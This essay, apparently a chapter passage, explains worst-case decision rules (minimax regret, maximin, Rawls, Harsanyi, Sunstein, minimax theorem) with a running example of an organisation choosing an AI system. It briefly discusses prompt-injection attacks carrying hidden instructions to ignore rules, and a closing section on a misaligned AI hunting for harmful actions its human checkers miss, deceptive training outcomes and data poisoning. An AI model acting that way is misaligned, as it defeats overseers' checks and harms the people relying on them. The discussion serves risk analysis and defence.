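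These results support using regret to ignore hopeless conditions. They are weaker evidence of robustness, since the best agent still failed on four fifths of its attempts at the harder maze. PAIRED also measures regret against another learner, so a solvable maze that is too hard for both agents looks the same as an impossible one.

### When minimax regret stalls

Regret can also mislead, because it can stay high when an agent has no way to improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The goal is at the end of one arm, and the agent can't see which. It scores 1 for choosing the correct arm and −1 for the wrong one. An agent that knew where the goal was would always score 1, but one that has to guess scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1 however well it has trained.

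Suppose the adversary can also build ordinary mazes, where the reward is at most 0.9. Regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9, so an adversary that seeks the largest regret builds only T-mazes, half with the goal on the left and half with it on the right. The agent guesses, and its largest regret is already as low as possible. It may still be useless in ordinary mazes, and it won't improve because it never encounters them. Under the rule, all policies with the same largest regret count as equally good, however well they do in ordinary mazes.

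Similarly, in the running example, honest and dishonest customers may send identically worded refund claims, and no system can then treat both correctly. A testing team that always focused on the cases with the largest regret would keep testing those claims indefinitely and might not notice that the system was mishandling changes of address.

Beukman and colleagues propose refining the minimax-regret policy in stages. Their method first finds a minimax-regret policy. It then freezes the agent's behaviour in every situation the agent could meet in the environments the adversary has chosen so far, removes those environments, and minimises the largest regret over the rest. It repeats this until no environments remain. The final policy keeps the original guarantee and, at each stage, reduces the largest regret in the remaining environments as far as the frozen behaviour allows. This resembles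 leximin, except that the refinement applies only where the agent can tell that it is in a different environment.

In one experiment, an agent had to pull the right lever out of 64. The answer was sometimes visible and sometimes hidden, and the hidden version carried ten times the reward. Standard regret-based training concentrated on the hidden version, where nothing beats guessing. Both the standard and refined methods succeeded there about 1 time in 64, but the refined method was also right every time the answer was visible. The standard agent failed at the visible version because it had hardly ever trained on it. Four simulated robots showed a similar gap when the adversary could give them an unguessable task instead of a walking task. The four-legged "ant" had an average reward of −50 after standard training and 257 after refined training.

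Beukman and colleagues built these tests to contain regret that no agent could remove, and they say stalling hasn't been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks. This is partly because existing methods only estimate regret. PAIRED's antagonist also has to guess in the T-maze, so comparing the two agents understates the regret there, which happens to steer training away from the maze. Better estimates of regret could therefore make stalling worse. The refinement also requires knowing which situations each environment can produce, which is feasible in a lever game but hard in an office.

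### Limiting the set to specified changes

Critics often say that worst-case models lead to absurd caution or set requirements that nothing can meet. LaValle gives the example of a robot's sonar sensor, which usually measures the distance to a wall to within a small error but sometimes misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. An engineer who includes every possible error in a worst-case model may conclude that the sensor is useless, and the robot will then ignore readings that are nearly always right. If the engineer leaves out the rare large errors, the robot can use the sensor, but its performance is guaranteed only when those errors don't occur.

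Fixed requirements have the same problem. An organisation that requires a payoff of at least 25 in every condition can keep the present process if it lists only the three original conditions. If it adds the epidemic, no option meets the requirement.

The usual reply is that a requirement can cover only the changes it names, such as any mixture of known customer groups, or any message that an outsider can send without a staff password. Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who defends worst-case reasoning in some circumstances, similarly asks that the threats be credible. Extra information about the distributions can also narrow the range of conditions. *Partition-based Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport with Order Cone Constraints* (2019) describes several attempts to add such information, because a Wasserstein radius alone may give excessively costly solutions.

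This reply answers the charge of absurdity, but it narrows the guarantee the model can provide. Passing a test on every message an outsider can send doesn't show how a system would handle a dishonest employee. Whoever decides to leave the employee off the list has judged that risk small enough to ignore, which is a judgment about probability even if no one states a number.

*Robust satisficing* avoids a sharp boundary. The organisation sets a target for the average loss, $\tau$, and requires the system to meet it on the kinds of cases already in the data. Away from the data, the loss may exceed the target, but only in proportion to the distance:

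$$E_Q[\ell(\theta,z)] - \tau \le k\, d(Q,\hat P) \quad\text{for every distribution } Q .$$

The method picks the system with the smallest $k$, the one whose performance deteriorates most slowly as conditions change. This kind of requirement permits a larger shortfall the further conditions change, so considering a new disaster doesn't make it impossible to meet.

In theory and simulations, Li and colleagues find that DRO does better when someone knows how large the change will be but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when the direction is known and the size has been badly underestimated. In their inventory example, demand was going to rise by an uncertain amount. Robust satisficing gave lower total costs than DRO if planners had greatly underestimated the rise and early orders were cheap. This advantage shrank as early orders became more expensive, and it reversed when planners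 had overestimated the rise.

For the organisation with records of 60% ordinary and 40% shifted use, the target can be an average payoff, with distance again measured by total variation. A target of 30 leads to K, which never falls below it. A target above 30 and up to 62 leads to B. A target above 62 and up to 84 leads to C, because B can't reach it even on familiar requests. The managers now have to say how much they expect from the system while use matches the records, instead of how far use might drift from them. Raising that figure from 60 to 65 changes the choice from B to C, the system with access to the accounts.

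## When is it reasonable to choose by the worst case?

Even after deciding which conditions are possible, a chooser needs a reason to consider only the worst of them. Few people defend maximin for every decision under ambiguity. Its best-known defender, John Rawls, recommended it only for situations with certain features, and most of the later debate is about how often real decisions have them.

### Rawls's three conditions

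In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He argued that they would choose by the worst case, because three things are true of their situation:

1. They have no reliable probabilities for the possible outcomes.
2. They care very little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
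3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Rawls's warning that these features work best in combination. Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and did not think it self-evident.

The running example fits Rawls's conditions badly. K guarantees 30, but B can yield 70 and C can yield 100. These are large gains, because the payoffs already measure how much the organisation cares about each outcome. B's worst payoff, 20, is also not hard to accept. Rawls's argument therefore gives the organisation no reason to prefer K to B, although maximin ranks K higher.

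Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006. In his example, option A leads to either $100 or being shot, option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and the odds are unknown. The maximin choice is B, and most people would agree, because an extra $50 is little compensation for a chance of dying. If the chance of being shot were known to be one in ten million and B nearly always led to the slap, A might be the better choice, so the example depends on the odds being unknown.

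Gardiner's requirement that threats be credible is widely shared. Hopster, who defends a version of the precautionary principle for climate policy, writes that all scholars working on precaution seem to agree that it requires a realistic possibility of harm.

Gardiner argues that climate change meets all of Rawls's conditions. In his view, the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage may be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable for the world economy. The claim about cost stretches the condition about small gains, since a manageable cost can still matter a great deal. The 2009 paper *There is no core to precaution* also disputes whether Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation match them better, and that nobody can rank those practices from weak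 to strong.

### Does a chooser always have probabilities?

The economist John Harsanyi thought Rawls's choosers should maximise expected utility. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious, badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires taking a flight, which might crash. Maximin picks the New York job, however unlikely a crash and however much better the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

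The example does not meet Rawls's conditions, because people know that crashes are rare and that the Chicago job is much better. It counts against maximin as a general rule, but Rawls did not claim that maximin was one. The example also depends on an assumption Harsanyi makes in passing, that the person has no chance of dying soon from any other cause. If a bus in New York could also kill them, both jobs have the same worst outcome, so maximin ranks them equally.

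Harsanyi's broader claim is that maximin gives reasonable advice only when expected utility would give about the same advice. A changed version of the running example supports him. Suppose K still pays 30 everywhere, while C pays 32 in ordinary and shifted use and −1,000 under attack. C now offers a small gain and an outcome that is hard to accept, as Rawls requires. In general, if $g$ is the gain from the risky option when things go well and $L$ is the loss when they go badly, the safe option has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of the bad outcome is above

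$$\frac{g}{g+L} .$$

Here $g$ is 2 and $L$ is 1,030, so K is better whenever the probability of attack is above about 0.2%. A defender of Rawls can use this result, because an organisation that can't estimate the probability of attack may still be confident that it is more than 1 in 500. Where Rawls's conditions hold, the organisation needs to know little more than that.

Harsanyi also argues that nobody can avoid using probabilities. If someone can choose between $100 if a candidate wins an election and $100 if the candidate loses, taking the first bet amounts to giving the candidate at least an even chance of winning, and taking the second, at most an even chance. By the same reasoning, a maximin chooser acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so, and never having stated a probability doesn't excuse a foolish decision.

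Any single choice of this kind fits some probability, but Ellsberg's urn shows that two choices together may not fit any. Harsanyi would call such choices irrational because they violate the postulates of Bayesian theory. He quotes two of these postulates, that preferences must be consistent and that a better prize must be preferable to a worse one at the same probability. Maxmin expected utility, which allows such choices, satisfies both. It violates independence, which must be among the postulates that Harsanyi describes only as more technical but equally compelling.

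### The least favourable prior

Abraham Wald's theorems from the 1940s give a more exact version of Harsanyi's claim. Under fairly general technical conditions, every undominated decision rule either maximises expected payoff for some probability distribution or is a limit of rules that do.

If there are finitely many options and conditions, and the chooser can mix options by dividing requests or tossing a coin, then for each undominated option there are probabilities for the conditions under which no other option has a higher expected payoff. To see why, picture each option as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs in the different conditions. The options and their mixtures form a solid with no dents. An undominated option lies on the side of the solid that faces higher payoffs, where a flat surface can touch the solid without cutting into it. The tilt of that surface gives a weight for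 each condition. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights are the required probabilities.

The mixing is essential. In the earlier example with payoffs (9, −1), (−1, 9) and (0, 0), maximin selects the third option, although no probability distribution over the conditions makes it the best. But an even mixture of the first two averages 4 in both conditions, so the third is dominated once the chooser can mix options.

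A *prior* is the distribution a chooser starts with before seeing new evidence. Someone who uses maximin chooses as if they believed the *least favourable prior*, the distribution that makes the highest available expected payoff as low as possible. In the original running table, K has a payoff of 30 under every distribution, so the highest available expected payoff is never below 30. It equals 30 only if an attack is at least two-thirds likely. An organisation that keeps K because of maximin therefore acts as if it believes an attack is at least that likely.

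This belief is weaker than the near certainty Harsanyi described. The least favourable prior can be quite moderate, and in the example with mixtures it gives each condition a probability of one half.

A better objection is that the implied belief changes for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Suppose an insurer again pays the organisation 40 points after any attack, and the organisation can divide its requests. Under maximin, it now sends three quarters of them to B and one quarter to C, which guarantees 52.5 points. The matching prior is 25% for attack and 75% for shifted use. The implied probability of attack has fallen from at least two thirds to one quarter, even though insurance does not make attacks rarer.

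A maximin chooser can still deny holding any such belief. The theorem applies to every undominated option, so an observer could find a matching prior for almost any sensible choice. Harsanyi wants the chooser to start with a prior and derive the choice from it, which requires some reason to adopt one prior over another.

### Priors without a credible basis

Dominitz and Manski doubt that such a reason is usually available. Their example is a 1977 proposal by the statistician Donald Rubin that survey researchers handle missing answers by putting a prior over the ways non-respondents might differ from respondents. They think researchers commonly have little credible basis for choosing that prior, so the method gives a false sense of certainty.

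Dominitz and Manski make a similar complaint about Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known 2007 proposal to define intelligence as average performance over many environments, with more weight on simpler ones. They know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely. If they are right, an organisation can't get a credible probability of attack just by favouring the simplest account of how customers will behave.

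Some Bayesians offer a default prior for such cases, under names like "reference" or "objective" prior. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) does not object to maximising expected payoff when the chooser can state a credible prior, but notes that there is no consensus on which default to use and that the choice of prior affects the decision.

Missing probabilities are a reason to give up maximising expected payoff, but they don't determine whether maximin or another rule should replace it. Dominitz and Manski find minimax regret appealing because it limits how far a choice can fall short of the best one available, whatever the true condition. The 2019 paper also uses regret, partly because maximin often ignores trial data.

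That remains true when the chooser can put bounds on the probabilities. *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) describes two ways to use such bounds, one based on the largest expected loss and the other on the largest expected regret. Suppose the organisation puts the probability of attack between 5% and 45%, and considers ordinary and shifted use equally likely if there is no attack. The lowest expected payoff is 42 for B and 39.5 for C, which favours B, but the largest expected regret is 19.5 for B and 18 for C, which favours C.

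A worst-case argument may not require unknown probabilities either. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) compares aversion to ambiguity and avoidance of risk as foundations for such arguments, and finds risk avoidance better. A risk-avoiding chooser can know the odds and still give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. For instance, someone who knows that an attack has a 40% chance might weight the attack column at 60% because it contains the worst results of B and C. B and C tie at 40%, but B wins at 60%. This chooser has to justify the extra weight rather than a claim that the odds are unknown.

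### Sunstein's four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, and puts them in what he regards as ascending order of force.

The weakest objection is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If avoiding a possible catastrophe costs a dollar, people should obviously pay it, whatever the odds. Sunstein replies that real disputes are seldom like this, because avoiding the worst case is usually expensive. He therefore doubts Gardiner's treatment of climate change, since steep emission cuts would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Eliminating the worst outcomes from AI would also mean losing very large gains in money, health and safety. In the cases people argue about most, defenders of maximin therefore can't rely on the condition about small gains and need another reason to accept the loss.

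A second objection, which economists raised against Rawls in the 1970s, is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by maximin. Suppose one option has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of a terrible outcome. The other has a 60% chance of something very bad and a 40% chance of something just short of terrible. A chooser following maximin would take the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein thinks this objection is wrong when the uncertainty is complete, because it relies on probabilities the chooser doesn't have. He accepts that it can hold when the chooser knows some bounds on the probabilities. If the chance of disaster is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%, a chooser who still puts avoiding it above everything else is ignoring useful information.

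The next objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman, following Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, and that we can infer those probabilities from their choices. Sunstein answers that one could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that doesn't mean the dogs know the odds. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, in which a political scientist could probably be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on that number.

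Sunstein gives most weight to the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. Regulators can often say, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe is above 2% and below 30%, which lets them use methods that need only a range. He largely accepts this but adds that exceptions do occur, and that people are living with some of them now. The objection gives an organisation choosing an AI system a reason to look for bounds on the probabilities before using plain maximin.

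Sunstein concludes that a chooser should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what avoiding it would cost. The chooser may be able to answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or net losses of $10 million. A chooser following maximin would ban it, but the possible loss is small enough that Sunstein would consider choosing by the best case instead. He also imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes, each expensive to eliminate. Spending the money to eliminate even one may leave nothing for dealing with ordinary hazards that have a 90% chance of happening.

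He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's, the two options' possible gains are not hugely different, and the cautious choice does not cause very large losses. Outside such cases, he doesn't think any simple rule works. But he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and waiting for more information would be imprudent.

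Sunstein suggests a less extreme rule, based on experiments on how people share out goods. Most participants chose to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. In the running table, a minimum of 0 in every condition excludes C, and B has the higher average of the remaining two. A minimum of 25 leaves only K. A minimum of −10 excludes nothing, so C wins with the highest average. Managers using this rule have to decide which results they could not accept, and can then compare gains among the remaining options.

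### What caution costs

In an earlier article, *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) judged that the rule generally reduces well-being when regulators use it. He also described improbable but extraordinarily large gains, which he called "miracles" and "moonshots", as a possible mirror image of worst cases. Rowell (2020), in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, contrasts catastrophes with "wonders" that make people wealthier and healthier. If a one-in-a-million chance of disaster deserves attention because the stakes are so high, a one-in-a-million chance of curing a major disease may deserve it too.

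If an AI system might cure a disease but might also leak patient records, and the leak is its worst outcome, maximin gives the system no credit for the cure. A defender of maximin can justify this only by showing that the cure matters less than avoiding the leak, or that other research would find the cure without the system. Both are empirical claims about what the organisation would lose, and a long list of possible failures does not support either.

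Current practice also has a worst case. A hospital that rejects an AI system for reading scans avoids the system's mistakes, but its doctors will still miss some cancers. If the worst outcome either way is an avoidable death, rejecting the system does not improve the worst case, so maximin gives the hospital no reason to reject it. An argument for keeping the doctors would have to show that they miss fewer cancers than the system.

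The running table overrates the present process, K, by giving it 30 points in every condition. If an attack overwhelmed staff and K's payoff there fell to 15, maximin would pick B. Years of records may make K easier to predict without making it safer, so a manager who wants to defend it as the safe choice has to measure its performance in bad conditions as carefully as that of the new systems.

Which option counts as cautious also depends on who is deciding. A buyer who does nothing usually keeps staff in charge, while a regulator who does nothing may be allowing companies to go on releasing powerful systems. The same concern about AI failures can therefore give a buyer reason to wait and a regulator reason to act at once.

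### Harm that nobody can undo

Rawls's remaining condition is that the rejected options have outcomes one can hardly accept. Many bad outcomes are easier to accept. For example, an organisation that wrongly pays a refund loses some money and can tighten its checks. Such losses roughly average out over many cases, which is partly why expected payoff is a natural guide to them.

Irreversible harm differs from other harm because it also ends the chance to learn and recover. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of a failure that would close it for good. Its chance of surviving 50 years is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%. Good results in other years can't make up for a permanent closure. LSE's *Risky Business* reserves the precautionary principle for total and irreversible ruin, such as extinction, and contrasts such ruin with local risks that do not spread.

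A sufficiently low payoff in the table can represent how bad ruin is, but the chooser still has to estimate that payoff. The payoff of C under attack must account for every later choice that a ruined organisation could no longer make, so managers who think only about the cost of cleaning up will set it too high.

Irreversibility also weakens the case for relying on redress after harm occurs instead of precaution. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that rules based on managing known risks can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She recommends arrangements for redress and suggests that insurance may be more constructive. Redress works for a wrongly denied refund because money can repair much of the damage. It is less convincing when someone's medical history is released, and it fails after a catastrophe that leaves no one to pay or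 receive compensation.

As with the network failure, maximin gives no guidance when every option could lead to the same disaster, even if the chance is 1 in 1,000 with staff and 1 in 2 with C. Anyone who cares about preventing the disaster will prefer the staff. The closer all the options come to sharing one catastrophe, the more the chooser needs to compare, at least roughly, how likely each option is to lead to it.

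Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who studies human extinction, drew a deliberately absurd conclusion from maximin. No available action reduces the risk of extinction to zero, so under maximin people should do whatever would be best if extinction were coming anyway, which he took to mean partying. Rawls's version avoids this result because it applies only when maximin secures a minimum that people could live with. If no option provides such a minimum, his argument for the rule does not apply, even though the outcomes are as terrible as he required.

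### The case for caution in AI regulation

Some legal scholars argue that AI as a whole comes close to meeting Rawls's conditions. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, replies to critics who think governments should ignore catastrophic risks from AI because nobody can quantify them. He notes that policymakers already act on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. When a technology carries a meaningful risk of catastrophe, he recommends choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad instead of waiting for better estimates.

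Tokson also thinks people can roughly estimate the risk. He divides human extinction caused by AI into three steps: someone builds a system far more capable than people, the system's goals conflict with human interests, and people lose out as weaker species have before. Each step has imperfect precedents. Programs already beat people at chess and Go, one system "sorted" data quickly by deleting it, and invasive animals have wiped out native ones. Multiplying the probabilities of the three steps, each given that the previous step has happened, produces an estimate.

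That estimate could be very wide. If each step has a probability between 10% and 80%, the product is between 0.1% and about 51%. Even so, this range may be enough to support Tokson's argument. A society that would make considerable sacrifices to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 40%. But his argument then depends as much on the size of the harm as on ignorance of the odds, and someone who maximises expected payoff would also find it appealing.

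He concedes that regulation could be unjustified if policymakers estimate that the benefits it would prevent outweigh the harms. His case also requires regulation to reduce the risk. If other countries would build the same systems anyway, the worst case might be the same with or without a national rule, so the regulator would need to show that the rule makes it less likely.

Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, includes runaway AI among the unprecedented events whose probability is hard to quantify. He calls maximin a "blunt tool" when precaution is very expensive. He favours a weighted average of the best and worst cases, as in the Hurwicz rule and alpha-maxmin, so that possible benefits count from the start. An official would identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider, then decide how optimistic or pessimistic to be in weighting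 them.

Farber argues, in part, that disliking ambiguity is more reasonable outside the laboratory than inside it. In an urn experiment, the urn contains only the colours the researcher has described. When two scientific models of a real situation give completely different results, people probably don't understand the situation, and both models may be wrong in some other way. An official who gives extra weight to the worst case is partly allowing for that possibility.

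Farber's other reasons are practical. His rule uses simple arithmetic, so senior officials, legislators and journalists can check the calculation. Elected or appointed officials must also state their attitude to risk, which technical experts might otherwise settle inside a complicated model. An agency using his rule would have to put a value on the best case, whereas an agency using maximin would not have to state what it had given up for safety.

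How well the rule works depends on which payoffs count as plausible. With 70% of the weight on the worst case, B scores 35 in the running example, K scores 30 and C scores 23. If C's supplier persuades the official that its best payoff could plausibly be 150 instead of 100, C's score rises to 38 and it wins. Suppliers will argue for very good best cases and opponents for very bad worst cases, so an agency using the rule would need to require evidence for both.

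Farber treats the rule as one of several tools. Researchers at RAND developed another, in which analysts run each proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. They then redesign the plan to cope with those conditions and repeat the process. This can help an organisation more than any rule for choosing among fixed options, because a redesigned system may keep most of the benefit and remove much of the danger.

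### What each side would need to show

Suppose a successful attack on C could expose every customer's file, so the organisation changes C's payoff under attack from −10 to −1,000. The other payoffs stay the same, and ordinary and shifted use are equally likely if there is no attack. Each pair of options then has its own threshold, the probability of attack at which their expected payoffs are equal.

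| Comparison | Cautious option is better if the probability of attack is above |
|---|---|
| K instead of C | 4.6% |
| B instead of C | 1.9% |
| K instead of B | 75% |

Someone who opposes C should describe a credible way for an attacker to reach all the files, then show that the evidence doesn't rule out a probability of attack above about 2% and that B would not expose the same files. They don't need an exact probability. But if the other options are just as exposed, the size of the loss is not enough reason to reject C.

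Someone who supports C could try to show that the probability of attack is below 2%, but a benchmark built from last year's requests won't help. Limiting the damage from an attack may work better, for instance by letting C open only one customer's file at a time. Evidence that C has larger benefits would also help. If C's average advantage over B without an attack were 200 points instead of 20, B would be better only if the probability of attack were above about 16%.

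Choosing K is much harder to justify, because its supporters would have to show that an attack is at least 75% likely, or that a payoff of 20 is unacceptable while 30 is not. The possible exposure of every file is a strong argument against C, but it is no reason to choose K over B.

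## When an opponent picks the conditions

The thresholds above are based on a fixed probability of attack, the same whichever option the organisation chooses. A fixed probability is reasonable for an epidemic or a change in who writes in, since neither depends on which system answers the messages. But attackers look for weak points in the particular system they face, and attack more often if they find one.

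Many of the complaints about maximin were that the worst condition might be very unlikely, like the plane crash in Harsanyi's example. These complaints are much weaker when an opponent chooses the condition, because the opponent will bring about the worst one on purpose. Suppose one message format in a million makes C pay out money that it shouldn't. If customers picked formats at random, C would make this mistake about once in a million messages, but a fraudster who has found the format will use it every time.

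### Zero-sum games and the minimax theorem

A *zero-sum game* is a contest between two players in which whatever one gains, the other loses. Suppose an organisation puts a filter in front of its AI system, and an attacker can try to get past it with either a forged refund claim or a message containing hidden instructions that tell the system to ignore its rules. The organisation wants the filter to stop as many attacks as possible, and the attacker wants the opposite.

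| Choice of filter | Forged claims stopped | Hidden instructions stopped | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Filter 2 | 30% | 80% | 30% |
| Fair coin for each message | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Running both filters on every message would be better. If they failed independently, together they would stop 93% of forged claims and 88% of hidden instructions. This example assumes that cost or delay allows only one filter per message.

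The best single filter is filter 1, which stops at least 40% of attacks of any type. An attacker who knows the organisation uses it will send hidden instructions. If the attacker had to choose first, he would still choose hidden instructions, but the organisation could then use filter 2 and stop 80% of them, 40 percentage points more than when it moves first.

Tossing a fair coin to choose the filter for each message removes this advantage. The organisation then stops 60% of attacks of either kind, even if the attacker knows about the coin, provided he can't see how it lands. If the attacker also randomises, sending forged claims 40% of the time and hidden instructions 60% of the time, either filter stops 60% of his attacks, so neither side can do better against a careful opponent.

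John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has a solution of this kind. Let $x_i$ be the probability that the defender uses filter $i$, $y_j$ the probability that the attacker uses attack $j$, and $a_{ij}$ the share of those attacks that the filter stops. The *minimax theorem* is

$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j \;=\; \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i\, a_{ij}\, y_j .$$

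When both sides can randomise, the highest expected payoff the defender can guarantee equals the lowest the attacker can hold the defender to, so it doesn't matter who commits first.

The attacker's 40–60 mixture is the least favourable prior for this table. The chooser may have no reason to believe that prior when nature sets the conditions, but a skilled attacker has an incentive to pick conditions in those proportions.

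Randomising makes sense here because the opponent can react. If the organisation knew that 70% of attacks would be forged claims whatever it did, filter 1 would stop 75% and the coin only 60%. As with the Laplace rule, mixing options gains nothing when the odds are fixed. *Why Be Random?* lists game theory among three fields with the most celebrated arguments for randomising, and asks whether random choice has some justification that the usual Bayesian analysis misses. Here, the justification is that an attacker who noticed the organisation always using filter 1 would switch to hidden instructions, and the share stopped would fall from 75% to 40%.

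### Seeing the draw and trying again

The 60% guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't know which filter he faces. He might be able to tell from the filter's speed or the wording of its refusals. If he can, he sends hidden instructions when he faces filter 1 and forged claims when he faces filter 2. The organisation then stops 40% of attacks when the coin selects filter 1 and 30% when it selects filter 2. The average is 35%, less than the 40% it would stop by always using filter 1.

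The guarantee also applies to one attempt. If the attacker can try five times, the attempts are independent and the organisation tosses the coin afresh each time, the chance of stopping all five is

$$0.6^5 \approx 0.08 .$$

Always using filter 1 would be worse still, with about a 1% chance of stopping all five attempts. To have a 60% chance of stopping all five, the organisation would need to stop about 90% of single attempts. Limiting the number of attempts may be easier. Locking an account after two blocked messages would raise the chance of stopping every attempt from 8% to 36%, unless the attacker can open new accounts.

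Tossing the coin once a day takes less work but gives the attacker another advantage. If he sends two forged claims and three messages with hidden instructions on the same day, the chance of stopping all five falls to about 5%, because the one filter running that day is weak against one of the two kinds of attack.

### Attackers with their own aims and limits

Real attackers want money, data or attention, and seldom care about making the defender's result as bad as possible. A refund fraudster gains nothing from the customer records that hidden instructions might expose, so he sends forged claims whichever filter is running. Filter 1 then stops 90% of his attacks, while choosing between the filters with the maximin coin stops only 60%.

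Other attackers care about both targets, but unequally. Suppose stolen records are worth half as much to an attacker as a refund, while either loss costs the organisation the same. If the organisation uses filter 1 for 74% of messages, forged claims remain slightly more profitable for the attacker than hidden instructions, and the organisation stops 74% of them. That is 14 points better than the coin, but it depends on judging the attacker's priorities correctly. If records were worth as much to him as refunds, he would switch to hidden instructions, and the organisation would stop only about 50%.

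Attackers also have limited time and money. If a fraudster spends $10 preparing each forged claim and gets $50 for each one that succeeds, he will give up once the filter stops more than 80% of his claims. Filter 1 would therefore deter him, but with the coin he could still expect a profit of $10 per attempt.

In the running example, this means the probability of attack should differ between options. When it was the same for every option, C had a higher expected payoff than B as long as attack was less than 40% likely. If attackers mostly ignore B, the cautious system, and its probability of attack is only 5%, C is better only if its own probability of attack is below about 24%. This makes C look worse than before, but the comparison still depends on how often attacks happen.

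An attacker may also not know which attack works. If he picks between the two at random, filter 1 stops 65% of his attacks, slightly more than the coin. That advantage lasts only until he has tried both and compared the results.

*Adversarial risk analysis* includes all of this in the decision. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020) describes it as an alternative to classical game theory in which the defender puts probabilities on the opponent's goals, resources, beliefs and reasoning. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) notes complaints that game theory's solutions are conservative and that it assumes common knowledge, meaning roughly that both players know each other's situation and each knows that the other knows. The paper also finds conventional risk analysis inadequate because it can't model an intelligent opponent's strategic thinking.

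*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) reports that most work on protecting machine-learning systems from attackers has used game theory, and recommends the Bayesian approach instead. *Adversarial classification* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018), which covers systems that sort messages or files into safe and unsafe, also considers the assumption of common knowledge unrealistic in security.

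Suppose the organisation thinks its attacker is either a refund fraudster, who always sends forged claims, or an expert, who knows how often the organisation uses each filter and picks the best attack. The organisation should always use filter 1 if the chance of a fraudster is above 40%, and toss the coin if the chance is lower. It therefore only needs to know whether the chance is above or below 40%. If it can't tell, tossing the coin still guarantees 60%.

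### Reasons to assume the worst in AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often assume the worst case. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) argues that people do this for several reasons and often confuse them.

One reason is that something is optimising against you. In his example, a misaligned AI system proposes actions and ten clever people check them for hidden dangers. The system will probably find a harmful action that they miss, even though only a small share of possible actions are harmful, because it is searching for exactly those. A critic would have to show that the system isn't searching for harmful actions or that none are within its reach. This is the same argument as with the fraudster's message format, and it supports maximin as a rule of choice, subject to the same limits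 on what the opponent wants and can do.

A different argument is that most of the possible outcomes are bad. Some researchers think training has more ways to produce a deceptive system than a reliably well-behaved one. But training isn't aimed at producing a harmful system. Shlegeris reasons that if half of the systems training could produce were aligned, people would have a 50% chance of surviving. The risk depends on how common the harmful systems are, so this argument supports maximizing expected payoff using pessimistic probabilities.

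The two arguments can apply to the same project. Suppose training produces a misaligned system one time in a thousand, and one in a thousand of the actions open to such a system would get past the checks. Only the first figure is reassuring, because a misaligned system would look for the actions that get past the checks.

Researchers also assume the worst in order to find general solutions. Cryptographers design codes as though someone were intercepting every message. They don't believe this, but a code that stays secure under that assumption will also be secure when fewer messages are intercepted. The assumption helps them decide what to invent, but a bank deciding whether to use the code still has to compare its cost with the risk it removes.

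Someone might also work on bad scenarios because effort matters most there. Shlegeris assumes that the chance of success, $P$, is an S-shaped (logistic) function of how far progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. A little extra progress then raises $P$ in proportion to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely and about 0.01 when either has a 99% chance. The same work therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much when the odds are even.

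Researchers who expect success should therefore plan for worlds somewhat worse than they expect, and those who expect failure should plan for somewhat better ones. No worst-case rule would give the second recommendation. A commenter on the post noted that the argument doesn't single out 50%, because other people may already be working on those worlds, or progress may be easier in others.

The fifth reason is that failure could happen in many ways that are each unlikely. Shlegeris doesn't think it's likely that a terrorist will join the people who label training data and poison it, but he guesses that there are a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63%. That makes it worth some people's time to close off these routes, starting with the ones that are easiest to close, but it doesn't justify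 choosing as if the worst of them were certain.

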